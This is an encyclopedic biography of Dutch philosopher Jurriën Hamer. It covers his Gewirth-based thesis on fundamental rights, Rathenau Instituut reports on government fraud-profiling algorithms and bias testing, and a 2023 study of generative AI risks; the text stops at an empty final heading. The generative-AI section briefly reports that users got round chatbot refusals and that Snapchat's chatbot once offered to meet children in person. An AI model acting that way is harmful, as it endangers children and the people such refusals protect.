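# Jurriën Hamer: legal philosopher and researcher at the Rathenau Instituut

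## Training in law and philosophy, and the doctoral thesis on fundamental rights

Jurriën Hamer (born 1988) is a Dutch philosopher and jurist. He took his doctorate at Utrecht University with a thesis on fundamental rights, the basic rights that constitutions and human rights treaties protect. He then researched digital technology at the Rathenau Instituut, where he was the first author of *Algoritmes afwegen*, a 2022 report on algorithms written with Lemmens and Kool. He has also written two philosophy books for general readers, one about free will.

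The Rathenau Instituut is an independent public institute in The Hague that studies the effects of science and technology on society. It dates from 1986, and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences administers it, according to *The dutch Rathenau Instituut* by EPTA, the European network of such institutes. About 60 people work there, and they advise both houses of the Dutch parliament and the European Parliament, both on request and unasked, according to the institute's *About us*. They do technology assessment, which is research into the social, ethical and legal effects of a technology, to inform politicians and the public. This research often concerns public values, the things a society wants to protect for everyone, such as privacy, equal treatment, safety and democratic control.

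### Education

Hamer's master's thesis in philosophy, *Inclusive Pluralism* (2013), is the earliest dated step in his training. In it, he argued that many modern liberals misunderstand personal autonomy because they disregard its social and environmental side. To correct this, he drew on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people lead autonomous lives only if their surroundings offer them worthwhile options. The Utrecht record names H.H.A. van den Brink and P.G. Ziche as his advisors. Ziche later wrote an article on hope with Deryck Beyleveld, who says in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* that he built his academic career on defending the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth's argument for rights became the centre of Hamer's doctoral work.

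There is less information about his legal training. His publisher, De Bezige Bij, calls him a philosopher and jurist on its author page, *Jurriën Hamer*. "Jurist" is the ordinary Dutch word for someone with a law degree. The page also mentions research at the London School of Economics but gives no year.

Hamer received his doctorate in 2017 with the thesis *Agential Pluralism: A Philosophy of Fundamental Rights*. It is volume 103 of Quaestiones Infinitae, a Utrecht dissertation series, according to the list that Bekkers reprints. Volume 99, also from 2017, is S. de Maagt's study of transcendental arguments in ethics. Hamer relies on arguments of this kind too, so his topic was not unusual at Utrecht.

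### Waldron and the question of who decides

Hamer starts by observing that people argue about what fundamental rights mean as much as about who violates them. Both sides in a dispute over refugees or healthcare usually appeal to some right. For that appeal to support either side's case, someone has to explain whether such rights matter and why.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher best known for opposing courts' power to strike down legislation, offers a way around that question. Citizens disagree about rights sincerely and after careful thought, and more thought will not end the disagreement, but they still need common laws. Saying that whoever has the correct view of rights should decide does not help, because every party believes its own view is correct. Waldron therefore separates the question of who has political authority from that of what morality requires. Majority voting gives each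 person's opinion equal weight, so an elected legislature should have the last word. There may be objective moral truths, but in Waldron's view they make little difference to politics as long as people have no agreed way of identifying them.

Hamer rejects the separation and argues that a proper understanding of democracy has to rest on strong moral reasoning. Waldron's position is vulnerable because the claim that each person's opinion should count equally is itself a moral one, and someone who thinks the wise or the devout should rule will deny it. Waldron can't settle that dispute by calling a vote. He has to explain why people are entitled to an equal say, and whatever reason he gives may well entitle them to other things too (an equal vote is of little use to someone whom hunger or the police keep from the polling station).

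A defender of Waldron could reply that politics should rely only on a thin premise about equal respect, because it is much less controversial than a whole theory of rights. This reply has some force as practical advice, but the premise still needs a justification, which Hamer wants moral philosophy to provide. Murray took a similar approach in a thesis at Durham University. One chapter discusses Waldron's treatment of moral objectivity, and another presents Gewirth's principle as an authoritative way to resolve disagreement about norms.

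### Arguing or acting: Habermas and Gewirth

A moral theory cannot settle deep disagreement by assuming values that one side rejects. Hamer therefore turns to transcendental arguments, which are arguments from something people cannot help doing to what they must accept in doing it. He compares one by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which starts from arguing with others, with one by Gewirth, which starts from acting.

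Habermas argues that anyone who seriously tries to convince another person already treats that person as free to answer and as an equal, and expects the better argument to decide. On his account, a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in such a discussion, and legal rights are what citizens must grant one another if they want to make their laws together in this way. In *The Justification of Basic Rights*, Rainer Forst asks whether basic rights express the sovereign will of individuals or rest on important human interests. His own discourse theory, which belongs to the same tradition, starts from the idea that people owe one another reasons for the rules they impose.

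Hamer sets this deliberative approach aside. Followers of Gewirth usually object that the rules of argument bind only those who argue. A tyrant who gives orders and never gives reasons has presupposed nothing about the equality of his subjects, but he does act, so an argument from action still applies to him. For a theory of fundamental rights, a more important difficulty is that Habermas leaves much of the content of rights to the people who deliberate. When they disagree about what a right means, his theory describes the conditions for a fair debate but does not help them settle it. Hamer wants to give participants in that debate a way to show that one good matters more than another.

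The drawback of Gewirth's starting point is that he begins with one agent who wants something, and has to get from there to duties towards everybody else. Habermas's theory includes other people from the start, because it takes two people to have an argument.

### Gewirth's argument in steps

Gewirth published the argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* outlines it. In the fuller version below, "I" means any agent, which is anyone who can act for purposes they choose.

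1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good, at least good enough to act for. (This need not be a moral judgement. A thief makes it too.)
3. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to act for it with any general prospect of success.
4. I must therefore regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means that I must hold that other people ought not to take them from me.
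6. My sufficient reason for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes I want to achieve.
7. Every other agent can give exactly the same reason. I must therefore accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to act in accord with all agents' rights to the generic conditions of agency, which are the things an agent needs whatever her goals are.

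Each of the seven lines states what an agent must accept from her own point of view, rather than a fact about morality from the outside. Gewirth and his followers call such steps "dialectically necessary". Beyleveld adds that the necessity is not purely logical. An agent who refuses the conclusion misunderstands what it is to be an agent, and so implies that she isn't one, but she need not contradict herself as someone who believes in a married bachelor does.

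Gewirth sorts the generic conditions into levels. Basic ones, such as life and mental equilibrium, are those without which a person cannot act at all. Others, such as accurate information, keep a person's capacity to succeed from shrinking. The remaining ones, such as further education, enlarge it. When rights collide, the right to a condition that is more needed for action prevails over the right to a less needed one, so one person's right to stay alive prevails over another's right to further education.

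### From needing something to having a right to it

Most of the dispute over Gewirth's argument concerns step 5, and whether needing freedom and well-being gives a person a right to them. A chess player may need her opponent to blunder to win, but that need doesn't give her a right to the blunder.

Kai Nielsen, among others, has accused Gewirth of equivocating between two senses of "must". They argue that an agent must oppose losing her freedom in the sense that she can't help minding, which implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming a right, unlike stating a need, presupposes a socially established set of rules. On this view, a lone agent who can appeal only to her needs has no rights to claim.

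Beyleveld answers the charge about "must" with a principle of practical reason, that an agent who wants some end ought to pursue whatever is necessary for it or give up the end. The chess player can give up winning, but an agent cannot avoid needing the generic conditions by changing her ends, because any other end would require them too. She therefore ought to defend them, and this "ought" is real, though so far it rests on her own purposes. This seems a good answer to Nielsen, because it shows that need can generate a norm. It does not yet show that the norm binds anyone else, which was MacIntyre's point.

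Beyleveld has several arguments for that further move, and one of the later ones uses two agents, Agnes and Brian. Each accepts "I ought to defend my conditions of agency against interference." Suppose Agnes had to be impartial, so that Brian's "ought" governed her conduct as much as her own. She would then have to protect Brian's conditions of agency from interference against his will, and accepting that means granting him a right. Beyleveld reasons that impartiality could have this effect only if an agent's "ought" about her own conditions already included a claim to rights, so Agnes's "ought" must include one too. A critic can answer that the assumption of impartiality added the claim to rights rather than revealing it.

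Beyleveld also holds that the argument doesn't need step 5 as a separate stage. Agnes begins with the conclusion that she ought to defend her own conditions, and universalises that directly. The result depends on how she universalises. If she does it distributively, Agnes must look after Agnes's conditions and Brian must look after Brian's, which leaves two consistent egoists. Beyleveld needs her to do it collectively, so that what Brian must accept as an agent also counts for Agnes. He argues that she holds her commitment as a member of the class of agents, not as Agnes. The central question in the dispute is whether a determined egoist has to think of herself that way, and this step is still the least secure part of the argument.

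This may not do much damage to a theory of fundamental rights, because Beyleveld has a more modest version of the argument for people who already accept, for whatever reason, that agents deserve impartial treatment. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. Nobody can sincerely grant a right and refuse the means needed to exercise it, so anyone who accepts Article 1 must also accept equal rights to the generic conditions of agency. This version does not bind the egoist, but it does bind judges and legislators working under a human rights treaty, who have to interpret fundamental rights.

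### What Hamer changes

Hamer calls his adaptation of Gewirth's theory Agential Pluralism. Gewirth ties rights to the generic conditions of agency. Hamer wants to protect those conditions and also the particular ones, meaning what an individual needs to act successfully in pursuing the life she has chosen.

The change bears on a known objection to Gewirth. Critics have asked why an agent should value freedom in general when she needs only the freedoms her own purposes require. A hermit, for example, has no use for a free press. Beyleveld replies that an agent must think of her freedom abstractly, as a standing capacity to act on purposes, and he wants the description of the generic conditions to stay abstract too. Peanuts, for example, are healthy food for one person but can kill another who is allergic to them. In his view, rights attach to nutrition or safety as such, and what these amount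 to for a given person is determined later, when the principle is applied.

This deals with differences in bodies and circumstances, but it is less clear whether it deals with differences in what people live for. A violinist's fine control of her left hand is not a generic condition of agency, since most people could lose it and still pursue most of their ends, but if she loses it, her life as she understands it is over. Hamer's theory can account for that loss directly. It also echoes his complaint, in his master's thesis, about liberals who describe autonomy without the surroundings that make it possible.

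Hamer defines fundamental rights as rights to goods of great moral importance. A good has that importance if it is essential to realising a person's rational conception of how they should live. He illustrates several ways of arguing that a right to a particular good is fundamental, but gives no closed list of such rights.

This definition depends heavily on the word "rational". Without it, a man who cannot imagine a life worth living without racehorses would have a fundamental right to them. Too strict a reading would let officials decide whose way of life makes sense, and would remove the protection that Hamer added for particular conditions. This is less of a problem for Gewirth, because he considers only what every agent needs.

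### When rights collide

Hamer contrasts his account with that of Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher who described rights as trumps. A right in Dworkin's sense defeats the ordinary argument that the community would be better off without it. If a right instead draws its strength from the importance of a good in someone's life, that strength varies by degree and can be weighed. This fits Hamer's view that proportionality is the correct method for interpreting fundamental rights. Courts that use this method ask whether a measure that limits a right has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would do as well, and whether the gain justifies the loss.

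In a hypothetical case, a hospital orders its nurses to work with bare forearms to prevent infections, but one nurse's faith requires her to cover her arms. The patients' claim concerns life and health, which are basic conditions of agency for anyone, while the nurse's claim concerns something most people could do without. Under Gewirth's ranking, the patients come first, and covering her arms counts only as one exercise of freedom among many. Under Hamer's definition, she may have a fundamental right of her own if covering her arms is essential to the life she has reason to lead.

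She may still lose. The hospital's aim is legitimate, and suppose that bare forearms do reduce infections. The next question is whether disposable sleeves, changed between patients, would protect patients equally well. If so, the order goes further than it needs to and the nurse should win, although her interest is the less basic one. But if the sleeves leave a small extra risk, somebody has to weigh a slight danger to many patients against one woman's loss of either her profession or her religious practice.

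At the end of the thesis, Hamer takes up the problem that incommensurability poses for proportionality. Values are incommensurable when there is no common scale on which to measure them. Gewirth's criterion offers a scale of sorts, since losses can be compared by how much each would impair a person's ability to act. It works best for goods that everybody needs. Once the particular conditions also count, the size of the nurse's loss depends on the life she is trying to lead, so the judge has to understand something of that life before comparing losses.

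Waldron had based his case for legislatures on the question of whether a judge should make the comparison at all. Hamer defends judicial review, with qualifications.

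## Work at the Rathenau Instituut and the 2022 report on algorithms

Hamer was working at the Rathenau Instituut by the spring of 2019. That spring he, Romy Dekker, Linda Kool and Rinie van Est gave advice on digitalisation at a conference of Dutch mayors, according to the institute's *Jaarverslag 2019*. It is unclear exactly when he joined or what job titles he held in these years. He was the first author of two reports between 2019 and 2022, so he probably led those projects, but this does not show that he headed a research theme, which would have made him responsible for other people's projects too.

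Hamer wrote the earlier of the two reports, *Cyberspace zonder conflict* ("Cyberspace without conflict"), with Van Est and Royakkers, assisted by Alberts. The 121-page report, published in April 2019, is about the international information conflict and how to de-escalate it. On the same day, the institute sent parliament a message about actions for "cyber peace". A few days later it published articles on what happens in cyberattacks meant for sabotage, espionage or spreading disinformation. In September, the institute proposed better regulation in another message on cyber peace.

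Kool and Van Est each wrote two reports with Hamer in this period. Eleven people wrote one of these reports, *De stand van digitaal Nederland* ("The state of the digital Netherlands"), which covers control and trust in the digital society in 60 pages. It came out in September 2021, and the Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2021* lists Kool and Hamer as its first two authors. Kool had also worked with Van Est on the ethics of digitalisation in the Dutch provinces and on protecting consumers in virtual reality. Van Est, who became a professor of technology assessment, also wrote about gene editing in crops and sensors for public safety.

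### Three agencies and their algorithms

On 17 May 2022, Hamer, Lemmens and Kool published the 93-page report *Algoritmes afwegen* ("Weighing algorithms"). The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations had asked for it after the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax service stopped many parents' childcare benefit over small mistakes and told them little or nothing about why. Officials already had plenty of guidelines on algorithms and human rights. The ministry wanted to know what the agencies that carry out the law were doing to protect those rights, and how they could do it better.

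The 2022 report focuses on profiling, which it defines as an agency's use of a learning algorithm to predict people's behaviour so that officials can select some of them for help or investigation. Most government algorithms are simpler, rule-based systems in which programmers write out every step, for example to calculate someone's child benefit from the statute. A learning algorithm derives its patterns from past cases, so even its developers have only a limited understanding of why it selects one person rather than another.

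Hamer and colleagues interviewed 13 people at three national agencies in August and September 2021. In November they presented their provisional findings to outside experts and agency staff at two meetings. They had chosen agencies that used profiling, said they were taking measures against its risks and agreed to take part, so the sample overrepresents careful agencies. The board of one agency and the data protection officer of another still declined to be interviewed. The researchers did not inspect the profiling systems.

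| Agency | System | What it predicts | What staff do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UWV, which pays unemployment benefit | Three "risk scans" | Whether someone is unemployed through their own fault, is abroad without permission, or needs help with job applications | Investigate, or offer help |
| SVB, which pays state pensions and child benefit | SWAN | Whether a pensioner on the single person's rate lives with someone | Investigate |
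| CJIB, which collects fines | Telefonisch Innen ("collecting by telephone") | Whether someone who ignored a second reminder for a traffic fine can and will still pay | Phone to agree on payment |

This method gives good evidence of what staff at these agencies thought they should do, but much weaker evidence of what their algorithms did. All three agencies described bias testing as a normal part of development. Computable, a Dutch IT news site, covered *Algoritmes afwegen* together with another study, which found that organisations were not checking their algorithms for bias at all.

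### From a pension record to the courts

Hamer and colleagues sort the rights at stake into four groups: privacy, equality, freedom and procedural rights. Under freedom, they mostly discuss the right to information, because people who don't know how an agency reached a decision cannot sensibly choose whether to challenge it.

Most of their examples of harm do not involve learning algorithms. From 2012 to 2020 the tax service kept a register of people it suspected of fraud, and in dozens of cases staff had added someone because of their nationality or appearance. People on the register could lose the chance of a personal payment arrangement. Staff made those entries themselves, but a profiling system that learns from such records can repeat their prejudice without anyone intending it. Leaving nationality out of the data may not help, because postcode can act as a proxy for it in districts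 where one ethnic group is strongly represented.

SWAN shows how a profile can affect an individual. Two pensioners who live together are each entitled to less than a pensioner who lives alone. Suppose a widower receives the single person's rate and his record resembles those of people who were found to be sharing a home. The algorithm gives him a high risk score, and the SVB sends his case to an investigator. After making her own enquiries, she concludes that he lives with a partner. The SVB then lowers his pension and reclaims the overpayment.

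The agency has to give the widower reasons, and under Dutch administrative law he can object to the agency and then appeal to a court. But the reasons cover what the investigator found at his home, not why she was investigating him. During the pilot, SWAN selected mostly men. If that was discrimination, he couldn't tell from his letter, and he could lose his appeal because the finding about his partner was correct.

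A legal challenge to the whole system can address how it selects people, as happened with SyRI. From 2014 the government used SyRI to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. It linked data from municipalities, the tax service and other agencies, calculated who posed a risk, and passed the results to the public bodies that had requested the analysis. Civil society groups took the state to court, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The ruling applied to everyone the system might have selected, but it came about six years after SyRI went into use.

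### How to test for bias

SWAN selected mostly men, but this does not prove that it discriminated, because more men than women may have been on the wrong rate. UWV staff described a test that accounts for this by comparing false positives between groups. A false positive is someone the algorithm marks as a likely fraudster who turns out to have done nothing wrong.

In an invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women receive the single person's rate, but 100 of the men and 40 of the women should not. The algorithm correctly flags 80 of those men and 32 of those women, and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 men and 48 of the other 960 women.

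- An innocent person has a 5% chance of being flagged, whether man or woman. By this measure the system is fair.
- The algorithm flags 125 men and 80 women in total, so by the number of people selected it is harder on men.
- Of the people flagged, 36% of the men and 60% of the women are innocent. By this measure it is harder on women.

These figures are all correct, and better programming alone won't remove the disagreement as long as the two groups differ in how often they are on the wrong rate. The Rathenau Instituut's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek* (2023), a later message to parliament, concludes that choosing a measure means choosing a view of what is fair, so politicians should know which measure each agency uses.

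Each agency had hired its own outside firm to check for bias and kept the results to itself, so *Algoritmes afwegen* recommends that agencies show how they test. It also proposes a national platform where agencies share expertise and work out how far to standardise the tests, and whether the law should require more. Openness seems the more important of the two proposals, because experts on a platform can agree on good technique but have no special authority to decide whether innocent men or innocent women should bear more of the errors.

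### Making someone responsible

The report's other proposals are mostly meant to make a particular person think about a particular risk. It recommends that every agency draw up a framework that turns legal and ethical requirements into questions and assigns each one to someone. In the version the SVB was developing, a data scientist has to answer whether the training data are representative, and a manager has to confirm that the organisation understands that algorithms give indications, not certainty. The report also recommends that agencies regularly check their frameworks against general tools, such as the government's impact assessment for human rights and algorithms, and compare them with other agencies' frameworks.

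Hamer and his colleagues worry that staff will tick the boxes and stop thinking, so they want legal and ethical training for all staff, an ethics adviser who is involved early in development, and panels of citizens who examine how a system would affect people like them. The SVB already consulted panels of 200 to 250 people.

The report is more cautious about ethics committees, which two of the agencies were helping to set up. At the expert meetings, many participants disliked the idea of giving such a committee a binding say over each system, as in medical research. They thought supervisors should apply binding legal norms, and that a verdict of "unethical" could needlessly stigmatise an agency. Several preferred a committee that advises and encourages debate. The report leaves the question open and recommends that agencies learn from each other's attempts.

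When the researchers asked about human rights, agency staff answered in terms of ethics or the European data protection law, the GDPR, and hardly ever mentioned human rights treaties. Some experts raised a related but more fundamental objection, that the core of responsible government lies in administrative law, with its duties to act carefully and give reasons. In response, the report includes these duties in the regular check on each framework. This is a rather mild answer, because citizens can go to court over a breach of the duty to give reasons, while agencies are free to ignore ethical advice.

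Privacy protection was the most developed, because the GDPR obliges public bodies to have a data protection officer. At the UWV and the SVB, these officers had blocked some proposed uses of data. The officer responsible for the CJIB worked at the justice ministry and also supervised other organisations, so a privacy adviser inside the agency did more of the checking. Hamer and colleagues want every officer to be positioned to intervene firmly. They also urge agencies to keep tightening their privacy policies, for instance on how long they store data.

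For citizens, the 2022 report proposes a public register of algorithms, explanations tested on citizen panels, and consistent language. UWV staff preferred to speak of "risk scans" because the word "algorithm" might alarm people. Some participants at the expert meetings feared that openness would help fraudsters. Several experts replied that some transparency is possible, and the report adds that an agency can nearly always disclose an algorithm's purpose and possible effects on citizens. This answers the objection to a public register, but not the objection to telling a person exactly which details in their file led to their selection.

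The proposals on procedural rights address the widower's problem. Agencies should review their complaints procedure whenever they introduce a profiling system, which only the CJIB was doing. The legislature should clarify how far an agency must be able to explain an algorithm that merely supports a decision. It should also consider restricting unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm finds groupings in unlabelled data. All three agencies avoided it because they could not explain the results, although UWV data scientists thought it might work better.

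A practice at the UWV shows why clearer rules would help. The agency's investigators did not know whether a case came from a risk scan, a tip or a random sample, so a high score could not prejudice them. But this also meant they could not explain to citizens why the agency had selected them. The UWV could avoid much of this conflict by withholding the reason from investigators until they finish, then giving it to the citizen with the decision.

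### The option of not profiling

All of these safeguards apply only if the agency goes ahead with profiling. The last group of proposals starts with the "zero option", which is to reach the goal without profiling. Officials would apply a proportionality test before they build anything. Hamer had defended proportionality in his thesis as a method for judges.

The agencies considered their systems proportionate. They had few investigators, and politicians expected them to catch fraud and provide quick service. Some of the outside experts thought the safeguards made the risks small enough, while others pointed out that data scientists, ethics advisers and bias tests cost money, which should also count when judging proportionality. Hamer and colleagues found that agencies did not always count those costs, and saw no sign that they always compared profiling with an alternative.

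They could not judge the claimed benefits either, because the agencies' figures were not comparable. UWV staff put their risk scans at 2.5 to 8 times as effective as a random sample, and the CJIB reported a 30% improvement over not using its instrument. The authors therefore ask agencies to evaluate effectiveness in a comparable way and make the results available centrally.

Even comparable effectiveness figures would not show what an investigation is like for an innocent person. If investigators found a violation in 4% of randomly chosen cases, and "eight times as effective" meant eight times as many violations per case, they would find one in 32% of the cases from the scan. About two thirds of the people they investigated would have done nothing wrong. If the scan were 2.5 times as effective, nine in ten would have done nothing wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the investigation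 is like for them.

A scan that finds people who need help with job applications does less damage when it makes a mistake, so the report encourages agencies to explore such uses. Part of the difficulty is that the agency offering the extra help pays for it, while much of the saving may go to other parts of government. The report suggests that the ministry could stimulate this work.

Some experts also objected to the focus on profiling, because rule-based systems often have a larger effect. These systems carry out decisions automatically, usually with direct financial consequences, and many are old, bought from outside and poorly documented. Hamer and colleagues agree, and recommend applying the same lessons to rule-based systems.

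### Dutch policy since 2022

In October 2022, the state secretary for digitalisation replied to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022), expressing her appreciation for the research. The government opened a national algorithm register that December. Parliament had asked for a compulsory register in 2021, so the authors had supported a plan that was already under way.

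Politicians wanted agencies to guarantee that their algorithms would not discriminate at all, but the Rathenau Instituut's *Non-discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022) told them that agencies could not guarantee this. That could be a reason to stop using the algorithms, or equally a reason to test them more carefully and be open about the remaining errors, the approach taken in *Algoritmes afwegen*.

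In June 2026, the state commission against discrimination and racism, which the government had set up after the childcare benefits affair, advised public bodies to stop using data-driven profiling in their work. According to Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026), the commission reasoned that officials can easily make forbidden distinctions when they filter people by postcode, education or income. One of its examples was the student finance agency DUO, whose checks for fraud with grants for students living away from home had mainly affected students with a migration background.

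A few days later, Amnesty International went further, demanding a legal ban on risk profiling by governments and calling on public bodies to stop at once without waiting for the law (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) discusses the limits of the most commonly proposed remedies and warns that the technology makes discrimination look objective when it is not. This seriously challenges the 2022 approach, because passing a bias test makes a system look even more objective. Hamer and colleagues had accepted that the answer might be not to profile, but they expected agencies to reach it case by case.

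Meanwhile, testing for discrimination has become somewhat easier. An agency that wants to know whether it disadvantages an ethnic or religious group needs to know who belongs to that group, and the GDPR sets especially strict rules for such data. Monterie (2026) reports in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* that in September 2026 the Dutch data protection authority told the finance ministry that the tax service may use these data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination. The state commission (Staatscommissie) also sees value in data that help map and reduce inequality, but wants explicit consent from the people concerned. Requiring consent protects them but could weaken the test, because those with the most reason to distrust the government may be the least willing to take part.

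## The 2023 study of generative AI

Hamer is the first of five authors listed on *Generatieve AI*, a study of AI systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. The others are Linda Kool, Bo Hijstek, Quirine van Eeden and Djurre Das. The study was published on 6 December 2023, according to Security Management's *Risico's van generatieve AI vereisen terughoudendheid in gebruik*. The Rathenau Instituut published the English edition, *Generative AI*, in 2024. The study is a Rathenau Scan, the institute's format for a short overview of a technology's abilities, opportunities, risks and policy options. Hamer and Kool had already written *Hoor wie het zegt* (2020), on the responsible use of voice technology. As first author, Hamer probably did a large share of the work on the scan, but the author list does not show who did what, and the conclusions are the institute's.

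The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations asked for the scan, as it had for *Algoritmes afwegen*. The team read the literature, interviewed eight experts and held a workshop with twelve officials from five ministries, six of them from the Interior Ministry. Two professors of AI reviewed the chapter on the technology. Most of the eight experts worked on law, ethics or governance, and none was listed as working for a company that builds generative AI models.

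Few researchers had studied generative AI in real use, so the chapter on opportunities consists mainly of assessments by researchers, companies and journalists. It is therefore a better guide to what informed people expected in 2023 than to what the systems later did.

### Abilities and limits in 2023

A large language model calculates which word is most likely to come next. Developers collect enormous amounts of text, filter it, and train the model to detect patterns in it. They then adjust the model for particular tasks and build it into a product such as a chatbot. Most earlier AI was "narrow", trained for one task on one dataset. A language model first goes through expensive general training, and adapting it afterwards takes relatively little effort. The Rathenau Instituut considered this breadth the most innovative feature of generative AI. The breadth also means a flaw in one general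 model can turn up in every product built on it.

The authors distinguish four roles for these systems and attach a doubt to each, which leads them from opportunities to risks.

| Role | Example | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Learning tool | A student asks a chatbot for help with homework | What skills does the student still acquire? |
| Production tool | An employee asks for a summary or a picture | Is the quality good enough, and do people want to hand over this task? |
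| Problem solver | A chemist searches for molecules that could become medicines | Are the answers correct, and can anyone trace how the system reached them? |
| Experience | Someone talks to a chatbot as a friend | Does this enrich the person's life or harm it? |

They thought the technology was not yet reliable enough for medical diagnosis or decisions on the battlefield. A system that produces likely answers will sometimes invent things. When Google introduced its chatbot Bard in the Netherlands, for example, Bard named a Christian Democrat minister as the leading candidate of a rival party.

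The technical chapter also has weaknesses. It says GPT-4 has between 1.75 trillion and a quintillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the upper estimate is more than 500,000 times the lower one. It also says that a model learns from new data once it is in use, but developers normally keep the parameters fixed at that stage.

Some of the study's assessments are also out of date. The study called it questionable whether a statistical system could represent concepts and causes at all, though it noted that experts disagreed. AI has since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A more modest forecast, that developers would connect the models to more and more programs, has come true.

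### Known risks that generative AI amplifies

The authors conclude that generative AI worsens several familiar problems of the digital society, including discrimination. Like profiling systems, language models can repeat the prejudices in their training data. They also have less data on groups that rarely appear in it, such as speakers of small languages. In 2023, developers could carefully curate a small dataset but not the huge ones that language models need, so nobody could guarantee that a model would not discriminate.

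Privacy is harder to protect because personal details in the training data can reappear in a model's output. OpenAI had indicated that it could not yet delete or correct such data on request. Models can also infer things that people never disclosed, since the way someone writes may hint at their health or political preferences. Impersonation has also become easier, as cloning a voice took about two minutes of audio in 2021 and only a few seconds in 2023.

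The Rathenau Instituut counts both accidents and misuse as insecurity. A chatbot may give wrong advice about medication or write code with a security hole, and a user who trusts it will act on the result. Criminals can ask for malware or bomb-making instructions. Developers train their systems to refuse, but users have often found ways around the refusals. The models are also more opaque than earlier learning algorithms, so developers can't reliably predict where a system will fail.

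Generative AI also makes disinformation cheaper to produce. In August 2023, NewsGuard, an American news watchdog, found 37 websites that used chatbots to rewrite articles from established media. In March 2024 it counted 739 AI-generated news sites with little or no human oversight. The two counts measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly. The authors also worry that people could flood public consultations or politicians' mailboxes with generated messages, which would give representatives a false picture of public opinion.

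Evidence on the environmental impact was thin because researchers had no standard way to measure it. Reported electricity use for training ranged from 433 megawatt-hours for BLOOM, an open model built by a collective of scientists and developers, to 1,287 for GPT-3. One estimate was that a conversation of 20 to 50 replies used half a litre of cooling water.

A few large companies own many of the models and decide who may use them, what to charge and what content to filter out. Some also run the social media where people discuss politics, while schools, hospitals and newsrooms increasingly depend on the companies' services. The study therefore treats the companies' power as a problem for democracy as well as for competition.

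### Risks that were new to policy

The authors call a risk new if it had played little or no part in Dutch policy on digitalisation and AI over the previous four years. The automation of work counts as new by this standard, although the institute had published a report on robots and employment in 2015.

Developers train models on work by writers, artists, translators and programmers, usually without asking them. Under copyright law, makers are largely responsible for reserving their rights, but they often cannot find out whether a developer has used their work. If they do find out, the harm is hard to undo, because developers cannot simply remove a style from a trained model. A model can also produce work similar enough to an artist's to compete with it, but not similar enough to infringe copyright. The Rathenau Instituut leaves politicians to choose between copyright law that favours AI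 and copyright law that protects makers.

The risks to human development are less tangible. A student who always lets a chatbot write the first draft may never learn to judge an essay, because that skill comes partly from writing essays from start to finish. People who get used to an endlessly patient AI companion may become worse at dealing with other people. Children need particular care; Snapchat's chatbot, for example, once offered to meet them in person. In culture, models trained on existing work may reinforce styles that are already popular.

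These are mostly questions rather than findings, and the authors present them that way. The concern with dignity and autonomy would suit Hamer, who wrote his master's thesis on autonomy and its surroundings, but any of the five authors could have written these pages.

The scan cites a calculation by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and OpenAI that generative AI could automate at least a tenth of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Employers might then need fewer people or give the same people other work. The International Labour Organization expected the second outcome in most cases. The scan also covers the people who check models' output for hateful or obscene content, often for low pay and with little legal protection. Making a chatbot less offensive to its users can therefore harm these workers.

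Many universities cannot afford to train advanced models, so they depend on technology companies' models. They also have too little access to the data and code to verify the companies' claims about their products.

### From skewed data to a product recall

A hospital might use a chatbot to advise patients with heart complaints. Medical researchers have typically collected more data on men than on women, so the chatbot would recognise men's symptoms more reliably. If it wrongly told a woman not to worry about her symptoms, she could get treatment too late.

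The scan's main remedy is the AI Act, the EU's AI law, which was still under negotiation. If the chatbot counted as a high-risk system, its developer would have to document risks to fundamental rights, act against bias in the data and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. For some systems, the developer could do this assessment itself. The European Parliament also wanted the hospital to examine the effects on fundamental rights, because some risks appear only in use. A supervisor who found that the chatbot fell short could take it off the market. The first of the scan's five policy options is to make such removal possible.

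The Rathenau Instituut doubted that this would be enough. Most developers and users of AI lacked the expertise in human rights to check their own products, and supervisors would have to oversee many providers under several sets of rules. More fundamentally, product safety law relies on measurable limits, such as the radiation a smartphone may emit, and discrimination has no such limit. If the chatbot misses 5% of heart attacks in men and 8% in women, someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Different tests for bias also rest on different ideas of fairness, as with the fraud algorithms in *Algoritmes afwegen*.

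The authors expected standards organisations and courts to provide the answer in practice, and wanted politicians and citizens to stay involved in setting the standards. They also suggested a permit system, in which a supervisor must approve a product before release. A permit could prevent the harm to the first patients, but the supervisor would still have to decide how much inequality to accept.

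The second option, to make legal frameworks future-proof, is based on similar doubts about existing law. European data protection law gives extra protection to data about health, for example, but generally not to data about someone's mood, which a chatbot can infer from a conversation. The authors suggest extending that protection to mood, speech, and facial and body data. They conclude that current policy may fail, and the scan supports no stronger conclusion because it did not include a full policy analysis.

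The other options are to invest in international AI policy, set an ambitious agenda for socially responsible generative AI, and encourage public debate about whether people want the technology. The agenda includes public money for alternatives to the big companies' models. One example was GPT-NL, a Dutch language model for which the Ministry of Economic Affairs had made €13.5 million available.

### The call for restraint

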